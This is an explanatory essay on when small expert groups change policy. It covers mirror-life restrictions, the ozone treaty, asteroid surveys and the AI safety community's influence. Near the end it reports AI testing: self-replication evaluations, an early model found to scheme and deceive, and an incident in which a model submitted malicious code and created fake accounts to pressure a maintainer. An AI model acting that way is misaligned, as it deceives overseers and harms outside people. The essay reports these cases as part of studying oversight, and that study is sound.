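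Before publishing, members of the group briefed officials at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, as well as the main American science funders. The article came out in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, 16 members of national academies and several people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. They wrote that most of them had initially been sceptical of the danger.

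Scientists seldom argue against their own grants, so their doing so is unusually good evidence that they are sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because the experts were asked to find a flaw in an argument, not to run an experiment, and a foundation that worries about human extinction had paid for some of the early work. An outside review gives more reason to think they are right. In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025).

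The history also shows that a danger can be obvious enough for several people to notice and still go unexamined for decades. Merton's point about multiple discovery applies to the idea, which at least three groups had, but much less to the hard work of bringing chemists, immunologists and ecologists together to check it. Without Esvelt and Relman, someone would probably have done this eventually, but perhaps only after many more laboratories had built their plans around mirror cells.

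### Scientists who think a ban is premature

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that a mirror bacterium would do well outside the laboratory, where it would face fierce competition from natural organisms and be unable to eat most of what they eat. He also thinks such organisms are a long way off, and told Ornes that they rank at about "position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity.

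Some evidence on survival counts against him. Since researchers can't test a mirror bacterium in our world, they can expose an ordinary one to mirror-image chemicals, which should give the same answer. Smith told 80,000 Hours that in such tests the chemicals are toxic only at higher concentrations than bacteria usually meet in nature or in blood. But a bacterium that survives in a flask may still fail to compete in soil, and nobody can settle that question completely without making a mirror bacterium.

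The claim about immunity is also uncertain. Some sugars on cell surfaces exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that supports restrictions, told Ireland that the next step should be to test whether the immune system would miss mirror bacteria. Researchers could do this with mirror-image molecules alone. His centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

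Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is more concerned about what a ban would stop. He has spent a decade trying to make a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror one might produce drugs that last longer in the body because our enzymes can't break them down. Zhu insists that mirror molecules are different from mirror life, and has warned against letting anxiety hide how much is unknown. According to Smithsonian magazine, he thinks mirror molecules might also be hazardous if they proved toxic or became pollutants. So he would prefer general rules for all unnatural molecules to special rules for mirror life.

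Adamala and Glass would stop before building a mirror ribosome, because they think the remaining gap to a living mirror cell might be small. Smith says the gap could be large or small, and that nobody is likely to know in advance. A mirror ribosome can't reproduce, so it isn't dangerous in itself, and Zhu has a fair case that the drugs it could make are worth something. Whether to build one depends mostly on how much better it would be than ordinary chemistry, which already makes smaller mirror molecules.

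The two sides disagree less about living organisms. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, and Zhu is not asking for permission to build a mirror bacterium. Mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses that mirror molecules don't, so a ban on creating them would sacrifice very little even if they turn out to be harmless, as Ellington believes. Ellington's stronger objection is that early bans tend to spread. He asks whether people should have stopped the transistor because social media would one day harm the young.

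Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, thinks that talk of mirror life distracts from biological threats that already exist. It can't have drawn much work away from those threats, since Smith estimated that about ten people were working on mirror life full time in 2025. It could do more harm to the credibility of the people giving the warning. If governments come to see it as a false alarm, they may ignore the next warning from the same people.

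### Meetings, refusals and statements

The authors held the discussions they had promised for 2025. In February, at a meeting in Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference there, participants drew up a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it to be safe. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had signed it. Further meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester.

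The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders announced that they wouldn't pay for research aimed at mirror organisms. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Refusing to fund such work was easy, because hardly anyone was asking for the money. These refusals could matter a great deal later, because building a mirror bacterium would be expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues mention that an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might speed it up, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites a comparison with the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The 2019 grant was less than 1% of even the lowest figure. Without large funders, a team would find it hard to raise this much, unless a government or a very rich person wanted the result.

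UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits. Both bodies are advisory, so neither statement binds any country. At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow limits rather than sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

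All this happened with little public pressure. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry after the *Science* article and was shocked when there wasn't one. The group worked mainly through officials, funders and other scientists.

A shared norm among scientists can fail, however. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos that became living babies, although most of his field thought it was wrong. He went to prison for three years, but only after the children had been born. Smith concludes that limits have to come several steps before the dangerous one, so that someone who violates them is still far from reaching it. He would consider the problem basically solved only when the norm is strong and governments both regulate the technologies that lead to mirror life and guard against it as they do against nuclear terrorism. The group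 has made good progress on the norm but has much more to do on the rest.

The most detailed plan so far is *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, who work with RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This is unusual advice on a possible weapon, but it makes sense if the organism would kill its makers' own population. Without that promise, a suspicious rival might start a programme just to keep up. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, the plan puts cooperation with China first and treats secrecy as impractical and destabilising. It also warns against waiting for signs of trouble, because by the first successful experiment it might be too late for any defence. Matthew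 Nicotra, a co-author, had also signed the *Science* article, so the plan isn't independent support for that article's warning.

Meanwhile, the underlying science has advanced. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell uses ordinary molecules, and the scientists who issued the warning support most research of this kind. But each advance in building ordinary cells from scratch makes it easier to imagine building a mirror one. Experts discussed where to set the limits again in Singapore in September 2026. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, which some of the meeting's hosts published afterwards in The Straits Times, reports that scientists still disagree about how early in the work leading towards a mirror cell the limits should apply.

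### The third footnote

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July, three days before RAND published its strategy. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. One of the seven is "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". The third footnote reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." A later footnote repeats the sentence in the definitions, and the twelve-page policy doesn't mention mirror life anywhere else.

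The U.S. government banned mirror life less than two years after 38 scientists published their article in *Science*, but the policy came from the 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research. The government would have issued something very similar without the article. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), a statement by the director of the NIH, presents the policy as a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and doesn't mention mirror life. Cobb's summary for biologists doesn't mention it either.

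The scientists probably deserve credit for the footnote. The seven outcomes mostly describe changes to an existing germ, and a reader could easily have decided that they didn't cover a new organism. Someone added the footnote to remove that doubt. The policy doesn't identify that person, and the officials Relman briefed in 2024 belonged to the previous administration. But the idea that governments should prevent mirror life had almost no supporters before the group took it up, so its work is by far the most likely source.

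The footnote also does less than the word "ban" suggests, because the prohibition applies only to federal money.

| Who tries to create a mirror organism | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| A university team with a federal grant for the work | Prohibits it; the university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years |
| A team with private money at a university that also receives federal life-science funding | Doesn't prohibit it; the university must report the work every year, and the government urges it to have plans to stop such research |
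| A company with no federal money | Doesn't prohibit it; the government encourages similar oversight and may count its absence against the company in later applications |
| A team that only makes designs on a computer | Doesn't prohibit it, unless the team works with a foreign person or organisation on a list of concern |
| A foreign laboratory with no American money | Doesn't apply |

The policy is also unclear about mirror ribosomes. A federal agency must send a project to a new independent board if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a prohibited result. Adamala and Zhu would probably disagree about whether a mirror ribosome project meets that test.

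The policy probably had no immediate effect on mirror organisms, because nobody was known to be building one. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no such work in October 2025, and Ireland reports that the scientists who wrote the warning also believed there was none. The scientists who had once wanted to build mirror cells had already dropped the goal because of the arguments, before any government had acted. Their change of mind is the clearest effect the group has had. The footnote makes it less likely that an American agency will pay someone else to take up the work, as the National Science Foundation did in 2019.

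Suppose, using invented numbers, that mirror life had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the whole campaign has removed a tenth of that risk. This would be a reduction of 100 microdooms, or about 2.6 for each of the 38 authors. If there was a 90% chance that someone else would have achieved the same in time, the counterfactual impact falls to 10 microdooms, or about 0.26 per author. That is close to the break-even point for an entire $10 million career, but most of the authors spent only a year or two on this, alongside their other work. If mirror bacteria could never survive in the wild, the campaign hasn't reduced existential risk at all.

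Any benefit also depends on the restrictions lasting until someone could build a mirror bacterium, which most experts put 10 to 30 years away. American policy on dangerous biology has not been that stable. The 2026 policy replaces others from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and the White House must review it at least every four years. A later administration could remove the footnote without asking Congress. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by Americans, including privately funded work, would take a new law.

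## What lets a small group succeed?

Several cases suggest that a small group's chances depend mostly on what it asks for and who has to agree. Thirty-eight scientists probably got mirror organisms included in an American funding ban, and the restraint they asked for required almost nobody to give anything up. In 1945, seventy Chicago scientists signed a petition asking a government at war to hold back its new weapon, but it didn't reach the president before the bombing. The size of the groups doesn't explain the different outcomes.

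### How a few people can have a large effect

People who enter a field early help decide what everyone else works on. A newcomer to a field of thirty can add a problem to its list instead of mostly working through the existing one, as they would in a field of 30,000. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, finds that a community of American experts played a key role in creating the shared international understanding behind nuclear arms control. They did so even though they were divided into several factions that shared rivals.

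A few people can also produce knowledge that everyone uses. A discovery takes the same work whether ten people use it or ten million, so a small group's discovery can have a large effect, but only if someone acts on it. The treaty that protects the ozone layer, for example, goes back to a three-page paper by two chemists.

Some groups need to persuade only a gatekeeper, meaning a funder, journal, supplier or agency whose refusal can stop a line of work. This works best when there are few gatekeepers. If five companies must all agree and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 33%. With fifty companies, it is about 1 in 70,000.

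Finally, a group can draft a rule before anyone else has a view. In 1987 Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, suggested that governments set up an official body to assess climate science. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalls that some officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

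### When governments need experts

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) explains why governments sometimes let experts shape their policies. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what is in their country's interest, so they turn to what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in the subject. Its members, who don't have to be natural scientists, share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal.

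The experts explain the problem, and officials use that explanation to work out where their own interests lie. If some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international agencies, their view of the problem can become routine there. A government they have persuaded may also put pressure on other governments, so the experts don't have to persuade every country themselves.

Haas accepts that power limits this influence. One study in the same issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters far from political conflict. The theory fits the history of the atomic bomb fairly well. Frisch and Peierls told the British government something it didn't know, while the Franck committee advised on a question officials had already largely settled.

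### Do small teams make bigger breakthroughs?

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 (65 million in the version *Nature* published in 2019). They measured whether each piece of work replaced earlier work or built on it. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. The paper's disruption index is then (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20), or 0.4. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the work together with its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites the work without them.

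Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. However, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. This may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, or because the teams feel bound to the plans they were funded to carry out.

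Other researchers then controlled for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reply in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that these critics counted citations for only five years, and that small teams' work often takes longer to get noticed. They reproduced the critics' result, but it reversed when they counted citations for more than about ten years.

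In October 2026, Huang and Xie (2026) made a more serious criticism in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*: larger teams cite more references, which automatically lowers the index. In the example above, a longer reference list might mean that 30 of the 60 papers also cite something on it, and that 100 more papers cite only the references. The index would then be (30 − 50)/(30 + 50 + 120), or −0.1, although the discovery is the same. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher, regardless of how long they counted citations.

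They also tried an index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranked a prizewinning or otherwise celebrated paper above an ordinary one at least 94% of the time, while the old index did so between 26% and 79% of the time, depending on the prize. That result may partly reflect fame, because celebrated papers usually have many citations, and a paper with far more citations than its references scores highly on the new index.

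The evidence on research papers now leans against a small-team advantage, although Huang and Xie didn't study patents or software and don't claim that adding authors causes breakthroughs. Even if the original finding were right, it would be weak evidence about small fields, since three people can write a disruptive paper in a field of 100,000 researchers.

### Two chemists and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, but he assumed they were harmless. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, worked out that chlorine high in the atmosphere could destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. They didn't know of any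 large source of chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as one, because radiation there breaks them apart and releases their chlorine.

Few scientists took up the problem. UCLouvain's chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, based on Haas's research, includes nine scientists in the United States, Germany and Britain, and Benedick and another State Department official.

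Their warning had quick results in America. Consumers turned against spray cans that contained CFCs, large companies stopped using them, and the government banned most such uses in 1978. Then progress stalled. In the early 1980s, new forecasts put the eventual loss of ozone at 2–4% instead of 16%, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped paying for research on alternatives.

In 1985 a British team reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies accepted that international controls were needed, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000.

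The evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone was still weak when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and most scientists thought the Antarctic ozone hole might have a natural cause. Proof that CFCs were responsible came over the next six months, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production completely.

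The scientists may not deserve all the credit for the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's commercial interests shaped it. CFCs had become barely profitable, while the alternatives would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. The physicist Art Hobson notes that the chair of the industry alliance attributed the alliance's change of position to a new scientific assessment. Both reasons were probably real, since the assessment also made regulation more likely.

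But the scientists' warning helped start the search for substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified the leading alternative in 1976, two years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and patented a way to make it in 1980. The warning also led to the spray-can ban, which left American producers with spare capacity and thin profits, and so with less reason to defend the old business. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas concludes that the scientists had their greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the choices facing every other government and company.

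Someone else would probably have connected Lovelock's measurements with the chlorine reaction within a few years. If nobody had done so by 1985, the British team would still have found the ozone hole, but with no theory to explain it and perhaps no substitutes ready.

### A search for large asteroids

Asteroids wide enough to cause a global disaster, roughly one or two kilometres, hit the Earth once or twice in a million years. In 1992 a NASA committee under the astronomer David Morrison proposed finding them decades before they could hit. Two years later a comet struck Jupiter, which increased support for the idea. In 1995 a second committee, under Gene Shoemaker, suggested finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years, and NASA adopted that target in 1998.

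The work needed few people. Astronomy's *Watching over the night* (2004) quotes Morrison's remark that more people worked behind the counter of a local McDonald's on a typical night than searched the skies worldwide, though this was no longer true by 2004. A handful of telescopes did most of the searching, and Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, puts NASA's spending at about $3 million a year. The searchers reached the target at the end of 2010, two years late. The Planetary Society's *WISE's near-Earth asteroid survey* reports that astronomers had found about 911 of an estimated 981 such asteroids, or 93%. None of the known ones threatens the Earth in the next century or so.

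The survey protected the Earth only through the small chance of finding a large asteroid on course to hit, because people would then have had time to deflect it. If no such asteroid was on its way, the Earth was just as safe before the survey, and only the estimate of the risk changed. If one large impact happens every million years, the chance of one in the next century is 1 in 10,000 before anyone looks. After astronomers have found 93% of the large asteroids and ruled them out, the estimate falls to about 1 in 140,000.

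That chance was still worth paying for. Twelve years of searching at $3 million a year cost about $36 million. Suppose people could deflect any asteroid they found, and one in a hundred of these impacts would be an existential catastrophe. The survey then averted about 0.9 microdooms in expectation, or a quarter of a microdoom per $10 million. This is close to the break-even point with malaria nets, even without counting the many people a less severe impact would kill.

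The same astronomers had less success when they asked for a more expensive search. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, which would need larger telescopes. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) says that the administration didn't budget for the search, Congress approved no new money, and little progress was made in the next five years. The new search would also have reduced risk by less than the earlier one, because the smaller asteroids are less dangerous in total.

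### Why climate scientists have had less success

A scientist described the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and thousands of researchers now study climate change, yet worldwide greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising. Stronger evidence can't explain why ozone negotiators did better, because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a broader scientific literature behind it than the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone.

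Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the treaties' different outcomes by what the United States stood to gain or lose from each. Cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancer and other harm to Americans for the country to gain even if it acted alone. Influential estimates suggested that the United States would lose overall from Kyoto even if every other country complied. It never ratified Kyoto, which set no limits for China and other developing countries.

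British and American policy gives some support to this explanation. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) points out that the United States pushed for limits on CFCs but resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the reverse. Both governments had access to the same science, but Britain had a large CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, which wanted to keep its market.

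Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein gives too little weight to the range of activities that cause climate change. CFCs had fewer than half a dozen major producers, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms, steelworks and burning forests. The costs of replacing CFCs and fossil fuels also differ. Suppose the CFCs in a $600 refrigerator cost $2. A substitute ten times as expensive would add $18 to the price, or 3%. Fuel is a much larger share of the cost of running a power station or an airline, and closing coal mines hurts particular towns.

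Benedick puts part of the blame on environmental groups that exaggerated the danger of global warming, while groups working on ozone had mostly avoided talk of apocalypse. He insisted that his delegation never overstate the evidence, so that opponents couldn't use exaggerations against them. That was good advice, but careful wording wouldn't have made coal and oil cheap to replace in 1997. Wind and solar power are much cheaper now, partly because governments that believed the scientists subsidised them. Emissions might well be even higher if nobody had warned about them.

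### What the successes have in common

| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | Large asteroids in 1998 | Greenhouse gases in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute exists | Yes, for most uses | Not needed | For some uses, often at a high price |
| Few actors must agree | Yes, a few producers and their governments | Yes, mainly NASA and Congress | No |
| The technical line is clear | Yes, particular chemicals | Yes, 90% of those over one kilometre | Partly; the gases are known but their sources are everywhere |
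| Restraint or protection is cheap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rivalry is weak | Partly | Yes | No |

CFC producers were rivals. European companies suspected that DuPont supported controls because it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, and DuPont wanted assurances that the treaty wouldn't give the Europeans an advantage. The treaty reduced both worries by binding all of them, which kept the rivalry from becoming an obstacle. Maxwell and Briscoe think such rivalry can also be useful, because companies that expect to do better under a rule may join environmental groups in asking for it.

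The conditions also fit the earlier cases. Asilomar involved few actors, and they gave up little by holding back. The same is true of mirror life, although scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. In 1945 the American government had no substitute for the bomb that it trusted, and it already saw the Soviet Union as a rival.

No single condition is enough. DuPont had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but it gave up on bringing them to market because CFCs were cheaper. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a very profitable technology attracts competitors and is expensive to give up. This makes it hard to tell which condition matters most.

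### Failures that nobody remembers

People remember a warning when it led to a treaty or when a disaster proved it right, so well-known cases are a poor guide to how often small groups succeed. Suppose 200 groups warn of different dangers and 14 of them change policy. If historians write about all 14 successes and only six of the failures, the success rate will look like 70% when it is really 7%. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, says that most research on epistemic communities has focused on groups of scientists and studied one case at a time. Single-case studies can show how a group gained influence, but they don't count the similar groups that failed.

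Policy change is also an imperfect measure of success, because a group that persuades a government to guard against a harmless technology has changed policy without making anyone safer. With five conditions and only a few cases, almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards. Someone filling in the table for ozone in 1986 might have predicted failure, since many informed observers thought an effective treaty was impossible and several governments insisted that CFCs had no practical substitutes.

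### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, clearly meets only one of the five conditions. Few companies can afford to train such systems, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. A small group can realistically talk to all of them and to the governments that oversee them. But this advantage is temporary for any given level of capability, because more companies can reach that level as computing gets cheaper.

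There is no clear technical line between safe and dangerous AI systems. An inspector can identify a CFC molecule and an astronomer can estimate an asteroid's width, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI system is. The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it allows increasingly capable systems as developers learn to do more with the same amount.

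Whether the other conditions hold depends on what the group asks for. Companies asked to stop building more capable systems would have to give up large profits while their competitors carried on, and the United States and China would each worry about falling behind. Barnett and his colleagues argue that AI that only assists people would be a more expensive substitute for such systems in many jobs. Such a request resembles the effort to limit greenhouse gases, but with stronger military rivalry.

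Asking for specific safeguards is more promising, because companies could test a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or protect it better against theft, without giving up the product. A developer that already does these things might even support a law requiring its competitors to do them too, much as DuPont supported controls on CFCs. The law would have to cover every serious competitor, and a test that took months would still set a developer back in a close race.

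AI researchers also lack some of the agreement that helped the ozone scientists. Forecasts of ozone loss varied widely in the early 1980s, but scientists broadly agreed that measurements of ozone and chlorine in the upper atmosphere could settle the argument, and within a few years they had. Specialists in AI safety mostly share a goal, but they and other AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what evidence would change their minds. If a model behaves well in a test, one researcher may be reassured while another suspects that the model detected the test.

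## What has the AI safety community changed so far?

The AI safety community has changed how companies train AI models, who tests them, and what some governments require of developers. The evidence is strongest for training, because the researchers published their work at the time. There is much weaker evidence for the most important claim, that the community has lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

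### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices between outputs, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer but few could write a formula for a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A program learned to predict these choices by scoring the clips, and the AI controlling the robot or playing the game was then trained to get high scores.

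If two clips score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^a/(e^a + e^b). A tie gives 50%, a one-point lead 73% and a three-point lead 95%. The scoring program also worked on clips that nobody had watched, so people had to rate less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to narrow the gap between what people want and what AI systems pursue, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the sources of that concern. They list academic work on learning from human ratings going back to 2011. Their contribution was to make the method work on much harder tasks.

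Christiano describes what happened next in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). An early attempt with language models in 2017 wasn't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which got the method working on language models in 2019, and other colleagues later turned it into a product. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, and it became a standard way to train chatbots. Few claims about the community's influence are documented as completely, from a stated safety concern to a method that companies use.

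Christiano still thinks the work was worth doing. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the method's deeper flaws. For example, people may approve of an answer that looks good but isn't, and a system might behave well until it is too late to stop it. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers would start on these problems.

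Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF had mainly removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI, and he gave RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that someone would have adopted RLHF eventually.

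Christiano and Habryka disagreed less in their estimates than in their arguments. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 at perhaps a few days.

Habryka probably had the better argument about the product. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some users. Habryka took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough, though he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also said that RLHF made public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026).

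But even 16 weeks is short if, as Dafoe guesses, safety researchers brought the method forward by two years. Two more years of experience with its flaws could matter far more than a few lost months, if researchers used the time to find something better. By late 2026 they had no proven replacement. Christiano told reporters that RLHF "will probably break down at some point" and that it was unclear which alternative would work. He put the chance of success for the approach taken by his own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, closer to 10% than to 50%.

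### Testers from outside

METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, led by Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. The team tested whether models could do dangerous things without help, such as copying themselves to new computers and earning money to keep running. OpenAI let the team test early versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, and the team concluded that those versions couldn't yet do this. METR became an independent organisation later that year. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing whether models deceive people.

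Both groups depended on invitations, because no law gave them access to unreleased models. A company that disliked their findings could choose not to ask them back. Companies still had reason to invite them, because in 2023 few people knew how to run such tests and companies wanted to show that someone independent had tested their models.

Developers have sometimes acted on what testers found. Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. In its report on the model, Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to a tendency to obey harmful instructions, which it reduced before the release. Apollo's warning was correct, but Anthropic might have fixed the problem without it.

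In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a more alarming result. During a test of its hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) finds that no harm resulted. Anthropic responded by investigating the incident itself and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

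Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. Their output also more often described the scenario as a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so the test put outsiders at some risk.

Testers can also learn things they aren't allowed to share. In Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano complains that three METR researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic but couldn't publish the results. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up became public, but without most of the reasoning.

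Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that she co-wrote a paper warning that companies could gain influence over their auditors, or use audit rules to keep out smaller competitors. Outside testing also needs someone with the power to order fixes, which nobody had in 2023.

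In October 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three years earlier, only a few companies voluntarily let a few small groups test their models. Those groups can't take all the credit for the change, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had also come to support outside assessment by the time the deadline was set. But the groups had shown that outside testing was possible and trained some of the people who could do it.

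### A government institute in London

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce's first chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". That November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

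People from the safety community helped shape the institute from the beginning. Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Irving, who had led the early work on training language models with human feedback, became the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

FHI had been advising British officials for years before that. Sandberg names eight staff members who gave presentations to Parliament. The institute also co-wrote a 2021 report on preparing the country for extreme risks, and several of its junior researchers worked in government for a time, advising on technology policy.

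None of this proves that the community persuaded Sunak. ChatGPT had come out five months before the taskforce, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met him in Downing Street. Britain would probably have set up an AI body anyway. Without people who had spent years thinking about catastrophic risks, that body would more likely have focused on familiar problems such as bias, fraud and jobs. This fits Haas's account of how experts gain influence.

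The United States copied the idea within days, and Christiano was head of safety at the American institute from 2024 to 2026. The institute survived a change of government, but with a new name and different priorities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes the Trump administration's early policy as a sharp turn from President Biden's emphasis on safety towards winning a race with China.

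### Three state laws

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, helped write and promote SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would also have required developers to have yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from technology companies.

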